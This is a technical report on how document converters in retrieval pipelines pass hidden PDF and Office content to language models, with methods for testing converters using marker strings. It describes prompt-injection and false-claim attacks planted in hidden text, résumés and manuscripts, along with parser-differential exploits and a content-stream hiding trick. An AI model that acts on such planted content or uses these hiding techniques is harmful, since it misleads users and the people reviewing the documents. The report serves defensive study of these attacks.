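# Document-to-text converters in retrieval pipelines and the hidden content they pass to language models

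## How a file becomes the text a model reads

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before it can answer a question about a PDF, Word document or spreadsheet, another program has to open the file and write its contents out as text. Any program that does this is a *converter*, whether it is a small Python library such as pdfminer, a large toolkit such as Apache Tika or the unnamed software behind an upload button. Its output can differ a good deal from what a person sees on opening the same file.

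### From upload to answer

Systems that answer questions over a large body of documents mostly use *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search step finds passages relevant to the question, and the model receives them along with the question. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the company's guide to its hosted version, gives typical settings. The service cuts each file into chunks of 800 tokens, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbors. It computes an embedding for each chunk and stores the chunks in an index. An embedding is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search then returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's, up to ten by default, and the application passes them to the model.

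Closeness here means similarity in meaning. In the guide's example, the best match for a question about going to the moon is a sentence on the first lunar landing that shares no words with the question. This kind of ranking does not depend on whether a person could see the sentence on the page.

Chat uploads take a shorter route. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the product extracts the text of a document and puts up to 110,000 tokens of it straight into the model's input. Anything beyond that is reachable only through a private search index. (OpenAI warns that the figures may change.)

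On both routes, the converter runs before any chunking or searching. In the basic form of each route, no later step reopens the original file, so a footer lost in conversion can't be recovered. If the converter keeps a hidden sentence, that sentence goes into a chunk like any other.

Some services send the model page images as well as extracted text. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API does this for PDFs but sends only text for Word and PowerPoint files. For spreadsheets, it parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. Claude also receives both the text and an image of each PDF page, but Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude* sets a limit of 100 pages for visual analysis, above which Claude gets only text. Cost explains much of the preference for text. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026)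 puts the cost of extracting text at roughly a hundredth of the cost of rendering a document and having a vision model read it.

Users do not normally see the converter's output. Liu and Ming (2026) begin their study of PDFs, *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, from the observation that the user sees the page while the model gets the text, and no screen shows the two together. Developers see little more. According to OpenAI's *File search* documentation, a search call returns the answer and its citations, but includes the retrieved passages only if the developer requests them with an extra parameter. Even then, the developer sees only the chunks that matched, which may be a small part of the converter's output.

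### What a file holds besides its visible view

In this report, the *visible view* of a file is what a person sees when they open it in its usual program with default settings. The *extracted text* is what the converter outputs for that same file. An *extraction gap* is any difference between the two.

The text a converter extracts can differ from the visible page because neither of the common document formats stores a page as plain text. A PDF stores drawing commands, each of which places shapes from a font at given coordinates. The codes in those commands select shapes and need not correspond to letters. To recover letters, a converter uses separate information, usually a table in the font that maps each code to a character. It may also use ActualText, a property that supplies replacement wording for a stretch of the page. Liu and Ming point out that the format's designers separated drawing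 from text recovery to support search and accessibility, and that the PDF standard never required the two to agree. A font can therefore draw an "R" for a code that its table maps to "A". A file can also contain text that is not visible, for instance because it is white, transparent or covered by an image.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files use Office Open XML (OOXML), and each is a ZIP archive of linked parts. In a Word file, the body text sits in one part, while headers, footers, comments and footnotes each have their own. The specification runs to more than 5,000 pages, by Li's count, and few converters are designed to support all of it. Formatting properties control whether text shows on screen, but a converter can read the text without checking them.

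A *hidden layer* is any place in a file that can hold text which the normal view does not show. The main ones are these:

| Hidden layer | Where it occurs | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible text | PDF, Word and PowerPoint text; hidden rows and sheets in Excel | Searchable text behind a scanned page; lookup tables |
| Comments | PDF and all Office formats | Review by colleagues |
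| Revisions | Word | Tracked insertions and deletions |
| Speaker notes | PowerPoint | The presenter's script |
| Replacement text | ActualText in PDF; image descriptions in PDF and Office | Screen readers, search, copying |
| Embedded files | PDF attachments; objects inside Office files | Machine-readable invoice data |
| Metadata | All formats | Author, title, dates, software used |

What counts as visible in a file is partly a matter of convention, and two studies of Office files use different standards. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the default editing window of Microsoft Office. It leaves speaker notes out of its catalog of gaps because PowerPoint gives them their own area. Li uses the slide show as the standard for PowerPoint, so notes count as hidden. The studies also differ on Excel page headers, which print but do not appear in the Normal view.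 Liu and colleagues count a converter that emits such a header as exposing hidden content, while Li counts a converter that drops it as losing visible content. Published totals of gaps depend on these choices, so comparing converters requires choosing a standard view before counting.

### Three decisions

Every converter makes three decisions about a file, which Li calls selection, interpretation and serialization.

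Selection determines which parts of the file a converter reads and which text it treats as visible. A converter that opens only the body of a Word file will miss the footer.

Interpretation determines how a converter handles stored values that the usual program would transform before display. Li's example is a budget spreadsheet whose total cell stores 1,000,000 with a number format that divides it by a thousand for display. Excel shows $1,000, but MarkItDown, Microsoft's converter from office formats to Markdown, writes 1,000,000.

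Serialization determines the order of the output text. A slide holds text boxes at coordinates, and OOXML prescribes no reading order for them, so the converter has to pick one. Li built a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" from left to right, but a converter that follows the order of the boxes in the file outputs "Client indemnifies Contractor". PDF pages with columns have the same problem.

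Selection produces the two kinds of gap that matter most below: *injections*, where the converter emits text that the visible view does not show, and *omissions*, where it drops text that the visible view shows. A wrong order or an unscaled number is also an extraction gap, even when all the text involved belongs to something the reader can see.

Liu and Ming give a test for which differences between a document and its extracted text matter. Let *V(D)* be the set of claims a person can read in document *D*, and *X<sub>e</sub>(D)* the set that converter *e* passes on. A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the right answer to the user's request. The extracted text is *sound* if *X<sub>e</sub>(D)* contains no material claim that is absent from *V(D)* or contradicts it. It is *complete* if it omits no element of *V(D)* whose absence would change the outcome of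 the task. Losing a page number is usually harmless, but losing the word "draft" from a footer may change the answer. Both properties depend on the user's request, which the converter does not have when it runs.

### One report, two extracted texts

Take a short Word report on a warehouse roof. Its body has two visible sentences and one that carries Word's hidden-text property. A colleague left a comment and later marked it resolved, so that Word keeps it in a side pane. The footer has a line about the estimate. Two converters might treat the file as follows:

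| Part of the file | Visible view | Narrow converter | Broad converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Two roof panels have cracks. Repair will cost about $6,000. | Two roof panels have cracks. Repair will cost about $6,000. | Two roof panels have cracks. Repair will cost about $6,000. |
| Hidden sentence | (nothing) | The roof is safe for ten more years. | The roof is safe for ten more years. |
| Comment | (nothing) | (nothing) | Did the contractor confirm this price? |
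| Footer | Estimate excludes scaffolding. | (nothing) | Estimate excludes scaffolding. |

The narrow converter reads only the body, which gives one injection and one omission. The broad converter gives two injections and no omission. Neither output matches the visible view, and neither has to label where a sentence came from, so the comment may follow the body as one more line of the report.

Even the narrow converter passes on hidden text, because the hidden sentence sits in the body among the visible ones. Liu and colleagues tested nine converters on Word text with the hidden property, and all nine included it in their output.

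The rest of the pipeline doesn't check the converted text. The report is far shorter than 800 tokens, so it becomes a single chunk. When a user asks whether the roof is safe, the search returns that chunk, and the model receives a sentence that answers the question exactly. In a long report, the default overlap would put most passages, including hidden ones, into two chunks. The narrow converter causes the opposite problem when a user asks what the $6,000 covers. The model doesn't receive the line about the scaffolding, and nothing in its answer will show that the line is missing.

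Li tested this step in isolation. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each received only extracted text and a neutral question, ten times per case. When the text included a hidden claim of a security certification, all three models reported the certification every time. When the converter had dropped a footer containing a pump's pressure limit, they always answered that the document did not state one. They answered correctly every time when given the text of a clean version. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, so the test shows how conversion affects an answer but not how a product with more tools would perform. Still, a model that has only the extracted text can hardly do better, because the hidden claim appears there as an ordinary sentence with nothing marking it as hidden.

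### Who plants hidden text

Research on deliberate planting mostly assumes that the attacker controls only the file, and not the converter, the model or the user's request. In the work on Office files, the document must also be valid and open normally. A hidden layer can be used for *prompt injection*, the planting of instructions for a model, but a false figure or an invented qualification can work without any instruction. Li argues that the risk is greatest when the person who inspects the file is not the person who acts on the model's output.

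Hiring fits that description and has the best data. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid skills, experience or other keywords, with no command to the model. The practice predates screening by language models. In the dataset with the longest history, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when the targets were keyword searches and conventional résumé parsers. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and had fallen to 0.67% by the second half of 2025.

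Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their checks support only an estimate of around 1% in one company's data. They estimate the detector's precision at 86%, so about 280 of the 2,030 flagged cases would be false alarms. They found no hidden text in a sample of 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of passed résumés could still contain it.

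People hide prompts in scientific manuscripts to get better reviews. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) summarizes experiments in which hidden prompts changed the scores, decisions and written comments of model-generated reviews, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which authors tried this on real reviewers. Liu and Ming list invoices and contracts among the entry routes, since companies routinely feed documents from outsiders into automated processing. Li adds templates on public repositories, where one doctored file could reach many users. The papers describe invoices and templates as plausible routes but do not count cases.

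Most hidden content is there for ordinary reasons. In a sample of 2,229 real Office files, largely from government sources, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, hidden text in 7% of Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets. Footers, which converters commonly omit, appeared in 56% of the Word documents. But Liu and colleagues, using different public datasets and their own detection rules, found hidden Word text and hidden sheets each in under 2% of files. Some hidden content is accidental. False alarms in the résumé study included decorative text in the background color and watermark fragments that conversion tools had left behind.

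Some hidden layers are worth keeping. *Ultraviolet* (2026), a field guide to PDFs by the software company OneOffTech, gives the examples of electronic invoices that carry their data as an attached XML file and the Europass CV, which embeds a structured copy of itself so that the online editor can reload it. On one client project, the company used the bookmarks and structure tags in very long PDFs to find relevant passages, and reports that the work ran about 50% faster and used roughly 70% fewer tokens. Scanned documents are the clearest case, because their searchable text is an invisible layer behind the page image, and a converter that drops all invisible text may return nothing from a legitimate scan.

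## Parser disagreement as a known security problem

A *parser* is the part of a program that turns raw input into structured data. When two programs parse the same input differently, security researchers call it a *parser differential*. These can be hard to spot because, as Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, each program may look free of bugs when examined alone. The best-known examples involve certificates and malware scanners, and are years older than the practice of feeding documents to language models. Extraction gaps are the same kind of problem, but the usual fixes work less well on them.

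### Input as a language

Much of the theory comes from a line of work called language-theoretic security. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a set of strings defined by a grammar. A parser should accept every string in the language and reject everything else. Programs that exchange messages should also interpret each message identically. In practice, different implementations of one format amount to "mutually intelligible dialects". They interpret ordinary messages the same way, so nobody notices the differences until an attacker writes a message that exploits one.

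Sassaman and colleagues write a sender's encoding of a message *M* as *E(M)* and the receiver's decoding of it as *D(E(M))*. An attacker may be able to exploit any case where *D(E(M)) ≠ M* and the receiver acts on the decoded message. To find such cases, they feed the same input to two implementations, treat each result as a tree and list the differences between the trees.

Ideally, one would prove that two parsers always agree. An algorithm can do this for deterministic context-free languages, a simple class that includes the query grammars of several common databases. No general algorithm exists for more expressive grammars. A length field, which gives the size of the data that follows, is enough to take a format out of the simple class, and both PDF and ZIP use length fields. Someone might still prove that two particular parsers agree, but no general test works for every pair of converters.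 Without one, converters can be compared on sample files, which can reveal disagreements but cannot show that none remain.

### One certificate, three readings

A web certificate ties a site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site and then signs the certificate, and browsers trust the signature. In the certificates of the 2000s, the site's name went into a field called the Common Name. Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, examined what happens when that field occurs more than once:

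1. The attacker requests a certificate with three Common Names: first the attacker's own site, then a bank's site, then an asterisk, which stands for any name.
2. The authority's software reads only the first name. The authority contacts the owner of that site, who is the attacker and confirms the request.
3. The authority signs the certificate with all three names still in it.
4. The attacker diverts some of the bank's traffic and presents the certificate to visitors.
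5. Internet Explorer accepts a match with any name on the list and finds the bank's. Firefox reads only the last name, the asterisk, and would accept the certificate for every site on the web.

Step 2 is an inference from common programming habits. OpenSSL, a library that some authorities used, let a caller loop through all the Common Names, but it also had a simpler function that returned only the first. Kaminsky and colleagues found calls to the simpler function in six open-source programs, including Wget and OpenLDAP, and found no program that used the loop. They also thought Internet Explorer's reading was probably correct, since no rule limited a certificate to one Common Name. The attack would still work against Internet Explorer, because the authority had checked fewer names than the browser accepted.

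Document pipelines have the same structure. A person approves the file after looking at the page, as the authority approved the request, but the model then acts on the text the converter extracted.

### Malware scanners and ZIP archives

Jana and Shmatikov showed in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* that malware detectors parsed files differently from the operating systems and applications they protected. So even simple, well-known viruses could get past the detectors with no change to the malicious code.

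Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Extract Me If You Can*, measured parser disagreement for PDF. Malicious PDFs often contain JavaScript that runs when Adobe Reader opens the file, so some detectors extract the script and analyze it. The researchers modified two versions of Reader to record the scripts they ran, then compared the records with the results of four open-source extraction tools on 163,306 files. The newer version recorded scripts in 4,704 of them. On average, the tools missed the script in 10.1% of those files and in 22.5% of the 1,443 malicious ones. The tools varied widely on the malicious files, with jsunpack-n missing 11 and each of the others missing more than 420.

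Some of the misses came from bugs. A comment inserted near the end of a file made one tool stop early, although the PDF standard requires programs to treat comments as blank space. Other misses came from features the tools had never implemented. In some cases the standard didn't cover the situation, or Reader didn't follow it. For example, the standard requires the keyword "endobj" at the end of an object, but Reader also accepts the misspelling "objend".

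Carmony and colleagues then used these differences in an attack. Of 55 commercial scanners, 30 flagged a working exploit in its plain form. After the researchers compressed the file, packed its objects into streams and encrypted it with an obscure scheme, none of 56 scanners flagged it, though Reader still ran the exploit.

Every OOXML file is a ZIP archive, which a converter has to unpack before it can read any XML. According to heise online's *Archive abysses*, the parser usually starts at the end of the file, finds a central directory of the contents and follows its entries to the individual items, each of which has its own header. The archive therefore describes its contents in two places, and the descriptions can conflict.

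*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers across 19 programming languages and found that almost every pair disagreed on some input. The researchers sorted the disagreements into 14 types and used them to bypass email gateways and spoof the contents of Office documents. LibreOffice was among the products that received an official vulnerability number. A Word file built this way could give one text to the program that displays it and another to the converter, even without hidden formatting. Alpha-Omega (2025), an open-source security project, notes that backward compatibility keeps both the features and the bugs of archive formats in use for long periods.

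### Where extraction gaps differ

Li calls extraction gaps parser differentials in which the second reader is a language model. The label fits, but it can suggest that someone has made a mistake and will correct it, which is roughly what happened with X.509 certificates. In a 2011 mailing-list message, *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, Sassaman recalled that the major affected parties had fixed most of the encoding flaws before the researchers presented them in 2009.

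An extraction gap may involve no bug to patch. Liu and Ming trace the gaps they describe to what the PDF standard permits or what implementations tolerate, not to a defect in any single tool. A converter that outputs a presenter's notes has read the file correctly, and some of its users want the notes, so its developers could reasonably close a bug report about them.

Much hidden Office text also falls outside the formal theory, because Sassaman and colleagues exclude cases in which two programs decode a message identically and then act on it differently. Word and a converter can both decode a sentence and the property that marks it as hidden, but Word then leaves the sentence off the screen, while the converter includes it in its output. Proving the two parsers equivalent would not prevent this difference, because it arises after parsing.

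The other complication is that one of the two readers is a person. A developer can run two parsers on a million files and compare the results automatically, but what a person sees depends on the viewing program, its settings, and the person's eyesight. Li notes that Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. Half-point text is technically on the page but too small to read.

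### Converter choice as a security decision

The choice of converter is a security decision if four conditions hold: an attacker controls the file, the model sees only the converter's output, converters differ in what they emit, and models treat that output as evidence. In that case, whoever picks the converter also decides which hidden content can change an answer.

An attacker can plausibly control résumés, invoices and other files from outside. This is mostly not true of a company's archive of its own reports, where conversion gaps affect accuracy more than security. An attacker usually won't know which converter the target uses. According to Li, some attacks work across the common converters anyway, while those that scramble reading order are more reliable when the attacker can predict the converter's behavior.

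The second premise holds for pipelines that pass on only text. It is weaker when a product also sends page images or lets the model open the file with other tools. In those systems, the converter still affects whether an attack succeeds, but it isn't the only factor. In Li's tests, the coding agents that unpacked Office files and inspected the parts resisted most attacks, as did a Notion backend that also examined the rendered document.

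Converters differ in some cases but not in others. When Li gave seven of them a scaled cell like the budget total, only Apache Tika returned the displayed figure. But swapping one of the nine converters in Liu and colleagues' test for another would not have kept hidden Word text out. In such cases, the decision is about settings and later checks rather than which converter to use.

Andarzian's *Email smuggling with differential fuzzing of MiME parsers* describes a message with conflicting encoding headers that the Evolution mail program decoded one way and the SpamAssassin filter another. The paper reports many such differences but few that anyone could exploit. An attack through a document is probably easier, since it needs no working exploit, only a sentence that the model will repeat.

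Li's experiment with three models bears on the last premise. The hidden certification and the dropped pressure limit were two of its four scenarios. Each scenario compared a doctored file, converted with MarkItDown, to a clean file that had the same visible content in a form that converters read correctly. Only the extracted text differed.

| What the doctored file did | Question | Answer from doctored file's text | Answer from clean file's text |
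|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a security certification in hidden text | Any security certification? | Yes, SOC 2 Type II | None mentioned |
| Put a pump's pressure limit in the footer | Maximum pressure? | Not stated | 80 psi |
| Displayed an invoice total scaled down by a thousand | Total due? | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Hid the letters "un" before "authorized" | Was the transfer authorized? | Unauthorized | Authorized |

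Each model gave the answer in the table, or an equivalent one, in all ten trials of every scenario. Li left out reading order because the result would have depended on the converter used. In a further test on 28 new documents with varied wording, values and hiding places, the same three models gave 84 answers from the naively extracted text, all of them wrong.

No model questioned the thousandfold jump in the invoice. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the total with the line items and correctly concluded that they matched, but this check couldn't expose the error because the converter had left the line items unscaled too.

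The results were uniform partly because the prompts asked for concise answers, and one asked for a yes or no, which left the models little room to add a warning. A model might add one in an ordinary chat, but only if something looked suspicious, and "unauthorized" is a normal word in an audit report.

### Why resistance to instructions does not solve it

Hidden commands should become less of a problem as models get better at ignoring commands in the documents they read. Defenses against prompt injection separate instructions from data, or mark outside text as untrusted so that the model won't obey it. A false certification can still get past these defenses because it is data. A model can classify it as data, obey nothing in it and still report it to the user as part of the document.

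Liu and Ming built their PDF tests on the same principle, planting harmless claims and answers instead of instructions. Omissions are even harder for such a defense to catch, because the dropped pressure limit is not in the text. A model also can't distrust every sentence in a document when the user has asked what the document contains.

### The standard remedies, applied to documents

The most direct remedy is to have both sides use the same parser. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a filter for database queries that takes its grammar directly from PostgreSQL. An attacker can't write a query that the filter and the database parse differently, but the filter works with only one revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

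Carmony and colleagues replaced the parser in PJScan, a PDF malware detector, with a modified version of Adobe Reader. PJScan's detection rate rose from 68% to 96%, but the comparison also excluded files that Reader couldn't open. Average extraction time rose from 0.05 to 3.9 seconds per file. The two Reader versions they used still disagreed about whether 349 of 4,725 files had scripts to run, largely because each version supported features that the other lacked. The researchers also considered imitating Reader's parser, but concluded that nobody could guarantee a faithful copy.

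A shared parser would remove the ZIP disagreements from a document pipeline but not most extraction gaps, because a single PDF library can draw one word and extract another. To close those gaps, the pipeline also has to account for how the text is displayed. It can read an image of the rendered page, which takes much more computation, or work out from the format's rules which text would appear, as Li's Prism tool does for Office files.

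Another remedy is a stricter format. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to keep an input language no more powerful than its task requires. PDF falls far short of this, and they list it among the formats whose validity no algorithm can decide in general, partly because it can embed JavaScript. Endignoux and Levillain (2017), who built the PDF analysis toolkit caradoc, describe the interpretation of PDF's low-level structures as a known source of confusion in PDF readers. A stricter version of PDF would prevent many of the disagreements over malformed files. Unless it also banned comments, notes and replacement text, it would do little about them, because they are legitimate features of valid files. An organization that controls its intake can instead ask for a simpler format. Li points out that viewers of plain text, CSV and JSON show the characters that the file stores, which leaves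 little room for discrepancies. A recruiter could require these formats from applicants, but a company can hardly require them from everyone who sends a contract.

Rejecting ambiguous input goes against Postel's law, an old internet custom that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues argue that the custom improves compatibility but makes parsing less consistent and therefore less secure. Rejection is a sensible policy for damaged or contradictory files. A pipeline can refuse an archive whose directory conflicts with its headers, and Carmony and colleagues thought that organizations could block malformed PDFs without harming users. Rejection is a poor policy for hidden layers, because a ban on speaker notes alone would have rejected most of the presentations in Li's sample.

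A filter has to parse its input to decide what to reject, and it may parse that input differently from the program it protects. Sassaman and colleagues criticize intrusion detection systems for this reason. These systems have to interpret input exactly as the protected program does, and can miss an attack wherever they don't. The PDF safety filters that Liu and Ming tested had a similar weakness. They covered only some ways of hiding text, and had nothing to remove when the page was fully visible but its text was extracted as different words.

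## Testing a converter with marked documents

The most informative sample files for comparing converters contain *marker strings*, also called canaries. Each is a unique, harmless string that the tester puts in one known place in a file. If the string appears in the converter's output, the converter reads that place.

### The procedure

1. List the places in the format that can hold text. In a Word file, these include the body, tables, text boxes, headers, footers, footnotes, comments, tracked changes, image descriptions and document properties.
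2. Put a different marker in each place and record which went where. PortSwigger's *Reflected XSS*, a guide to a similar test for websites, recommends about eight random letters and digits. That is short enough to survive most input checks and long enough to make an accidental match very unlikely.
3. Open the file in a named program at its default settings, and label each marker visible or hidden.
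4. Run the converter at its default settings. Write down its version and the exact command.
5. Search the output for every marker. Count hidden markers that appear as injections and missing visible markers as omissions.
6. Change one option and repeat. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that the converter pandoc kept the address behind a link when writing Markdown and dropped it when writing plain text.

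Markers should be meaningless words, never instructions. A marker phrased as a command could trigger a prompt-injection filter somewhere in the pipeline, and its absence from the output would then not show whether the converter had removed it. If a model reads the output, the result would also depend on whether the model follows the command.

The test file needs checking too. *CrackedPDFs* accepted a file only if the marker was absent from the clean copy and present in the raw contents of the marked copy. Li dumped the raw text of every XML part to confirm that any marker missing from the output had been in the file. Li also logged which parts of the ZIP archive each converter written in Python opened. The log helps explain omissions. If a converter never opens the footer part, for example, changing the output format probably won't make the footer appear.

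One marker per place is enough to test selection, but testing interpretation requires two, one for the displayed value and one for the stored value. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a spreadsheet cell holds both a formula and an old saved result. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, while a converter with no formula engine returns the saved 92,874. To test reading order, Li put four text boxes on a slide in two rows and shifted them slightly. The order in the file, the order by exact coordinates and the order a person would read them in were then all different, so Li could tell from the output which rule a converter followed.

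### A worked example

Suppose a one-page Word file has eight markers, and the tester labels them in Word's print layout. Two imaginary converters produce these results:

| Location | Marker | Print layout | Converter A | Converter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body paragraph | tavornik | Visible | Present | Present |
| Header | belmusod | Visible | Missing | Present |
| Footer | goripant | Visible | Missing | Present |
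| Footnote | mufedral | Visible | Missing | Present |
| Hidden text in the body | kisovunt | Hidden | Present | Present |
| Resolved comment | pedrolim | Hidden | Missing | Present |
| Image description | zanuberk | Hidden | Missing | Present |
| Title property | dolvimer | Hidden | Missing | Present |

Converter A has one injection and three omissions, while Converter B has four injections and no omissions. Each has four gaps and matches the visible view in four of eight places, so a single score would be the same for both.

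Based on these rows, Converter A is a bad choice for equipment manuals that put safety limits in the footer. Converter B is riskier for résumés from strangers, because it gives them four places to hide a claim.

Counting only injections is also inadequate, because a converter can score well by extracting very little of a document. In the Word tests by Liu and colleagues, the python-docx library output one of eight hidden items, the fewest of any tool, but in Li's tests it also dropped six kinds of visible content.

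Scores also depend on which locations the tester chose. Li counted one Word injection for Docling, an open-source converter from IBM, while Liu and colleagues counted four. The two studies tested different sets of locations, and perhaps different versions of Docling. Liu and colleagues give every hiding method equal weight and caution that their averages describe the test set, not the documents people use. With a table of results by location, readers can apply other weights, such as how often each feature occurs in their own files.

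A small test of a converter that runs locally can be reliable. Liu and colleagues tried each hiding method in ten different documents, and each tool handled a given method the same way in all ten.

### Finding locations in the converter's code

The first step of the procedure is the hardest for Office files because OOXML defines thousands of elements and attributes. Li built a list from the source code of the libraries that read them.

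Searching the code for element names doesn't work well, because many libraries declare each name once and then refer to it indirectly. In python-pptx, a library for PowerPoint files, one line declares that a run of text may contain an element called "a:rPr". When Python creates the class, the library adds a property that looks up this element. Code elsewhere uses "run.rPr", which contains neither the full element name nor a visible lookup. A standard analysis of function calls and text strings found only two element names in python-pptx.

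Li's analysis reads the declarations instead. For each declaration, it records the element's name and the type of object the element leads to. It then links these types into a graph of which types can contain which, and follows it to find every element the library can reach. This found 179 elements and 67 attributes in python-pptx, 122 and 58 in python-docx, and 682 and 93 in openpyxl, which reads Excel files. Many of these hold no text, but some control whether a slide is hidden or where a shape is placed.

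The code analysis lists what a library can read, which may be much more than a converter built on it writes out. Li therefore put markers in the places that can hold text and ran ten converters on the marked files. This second stage treats the converter as a black box, so it works for programs in any language. It also finds cases that the code analysis misses, such as code that reads an attribute directly. At 31 locations, the output of at least one converter differed from the visible view, 19 through injection and 12 through omission.

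A list of locations taken from one library's code is better for finding injections than omissions. If the library can't read footers, for example, they won't be on the list. A tester using such a list should add locations from other libraries or the format's specification.

### Finding gaps from the format

Liu and Ming started from the PDF format, using the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that list the objects in a PDF and the values each may take. A language model searched the tables for places where two programs might reasonably behave differently, and had to quote the table entry behind each suggestion. The researchers treated the suggestions only as hypotheses to test.

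The researchers turned the suggestions that could affect drawing or text extraction into 532 groups of PDF variants, and ran every variant through several open-source PDF engines. In 154 groups, at least two engines drew the page differently or extracted different text. The extracted text differed in 72 of these, and they dropped the rest because a purely visual difference can't change what a text pipeline gives the model.

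Many of the 72 groups were versions of the same problem. Liu and Ming merged those with the same output pattern and underlying cause, then built one minimal file for each. A case counted as a confirmed gap if it met three conditions:

- The page had a stable visible reading.
- The extracted text was not empty and differed from the page.
- One main mechanism explained the difference.

That left 25 gaps, which the researchers describe as a set of robust cases and not as complete coverage of PDF.

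Comparing engines with each other won't reveal a sentence that every engine extracts but none draws on the page. A test of a particular converter therefore has to compare its output with the page. In their final tests, Liu and Ming did this for the ten tools that can both draw pages and extract text. They checked each tool's text against its own image of the page, first with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images, and then by eye.

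Minimal files might behave differently from real ones, so the researchers also reproduced 14 of the gaps in an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. Each marker was recovered by at least one of six text-extraction pipelines.

Liu and colleagues used a similar process for Office files. A language model read the OOXML specification in 23 chunks and proposed 639 candidates, of which 542 became working test files. Only 412 of those looked the way the model had predicted when opened in Office, which is a good reason to open every test file before labeling its markers. At least one of 13 tools emitted the undisplayed text in 163 files. Removing 104 duplicates and 38 cases outside the study's scope, such as white text, left 21 hiding methods.

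### How a test can mislead

Putting several hiding methods in one file makes the result harder to interpret. If a converter drops a sentence that is both white and off the page, the tester can't tell whether color or position was the cause. OneOffTech compared parsers using a single PDF with examples of every technique, and presented the results as a starting point for readers' own tests. The PDF Association, an industry body, is stricter in its Isartor test suite for programs that validate archival PDFs, where each file tests only one aspect of the standard whenever possible. An Office file with eight markers is a reasonable first test, because each marker has its own location. If a result is unexpected, the tester should run a second test with that marker alone.

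A crash can look like a good result because a converter that returns nothing returns no hidden text. Liu and Ming avoid this mistake by recording which of four outcomes occurs: the marker, the visible text, a predictable garbled string, or nothing. They count missing output and errors as availability failures rather than clean results. Adobe Acrobat, for example, failed to export text from several files with incomplete font data. The simplest safeguard is to put a marker in the ordinary visible text of every file. If that marker is missing too, the conversion probably failed. Validator tests need a similar control, since a program that rejected every file would get a perfect score on a suite containing only deliberately broken files. According to the PDF Association's *first set of candidate verapdf corpus files delivered*, the newer veraPDF files include some that should pass validation.

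An exact search can miss a marker that the converter has changed. In one of Liu and Ming's files, the page shows "LARK-27" and a hidden suffix adds "XQ9". Four of seven PDF loaders returned "LARK-27XQ9". Another moved the suffix to the front, one kept only the suffix's first letter, and one removed it. A search for the full string would miss the hidden text that two of these last three loaders returned. OneOffTech found that some parsers turned invisible characters into spaces, which split words.

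Liu and colleagues normalize whitespace before they search, which handles spacing but not moved or shortened markers. Searching for fragments also helps, as does reading the output whenever a marker seems to be missing. Some font tricks may leave no marker to find. One of Liu and Ming's files displays "ABC", but one loader extracted "CAB" and two others returned the internal names of the letter shapes. A results table therefore needs a "changed" category alongside "present" and "missing".

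The size of the hidden text can matter too. When Liu and Ming tested the assistant Kimi, its file-extraction path largely removed hidden paragraphs but often let through a hidden suffix inside a visible line. A tester who used only hidden paragraphs would have overestimated how well the path filters hidden text.

Whether a marker is labeled visible depends on the program used to view the document. Li describes a Word sentence that reads "the contract is valid", with the word "not" in a floating text box anchored before "valid". Whether a person reads the contract as valid can depend on where the program draws the box. LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look gave the same reading order for 25 of Li's 26 test slides, but one of the two misread the number format in the budget spreadsheet. Liu and Ming gave language models only documents in which the planted claim was invisible in all ten of their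 rendering tools. An organization choosing a converter should label markers according to how they appear in the program its own reviewers use. A second viewer is useful for finding labels that depend on the program.

Results for a library may not apply to a converter that wraps it. MarkItDown and Unstructured both build on format-specific libraries. In Li's PowerPoint tests, python-pptx emitted hidden text from seven locations, MarkItDown from nine and Unstructured from five. The data-analysis library pandas reads Excel files with openpyxl by default but emitted three kinds of hidden content where openpyxl emitted four. Including a wrapper in a comparison can also count the same parser twice, so Liu and Ming left out a loader based on PDFPlumber, which relies on the same parser family as PDFMiner. To find out what a model will receive, the tester has to run the pipeline's wrapper with the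 same arguments.

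## Choosing a PDF text extractor: invisible text and the options for dropping it

Most PDF loaders extract text with one of a handful of libraries. pdfminer.six and pypdf are Python libraries, and pdfplumber wraps pdfminer.six and adds layout and table tools. PyMuPDF is the Python interface to MuPDF, a C library from the company Artifex. PDFium is Chrome's PDF engine, Poppler supplies the pdftotext command on many Linux systems, and PDFBox is the Apache project's Java library, which Tika uses for PDFs. At their default settings, all seven return some text that a reader can't see. They differ more in the detail they provide about each character, which a developer needs to drop invisible text.

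### How an extractor reads a page

A page's text is stored in its *content stream*, a list of instructions that programs run in order. Each instruction puts its values first and a short operator last. The stream below contains five lines of text, but a reader can see only one of them. Everything after a percent sign is a comment.

```
BT                        % begin text
/F1 12 Tf                 % use font F1 at 12 points
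72 700 Td                 % go to a point near the top left of the page
(Invoice 4417) Tj         % show this string
0 -20 Td  3 Tr            % next line; rendering mode 3 paints nothing
(lumidrav) Tj
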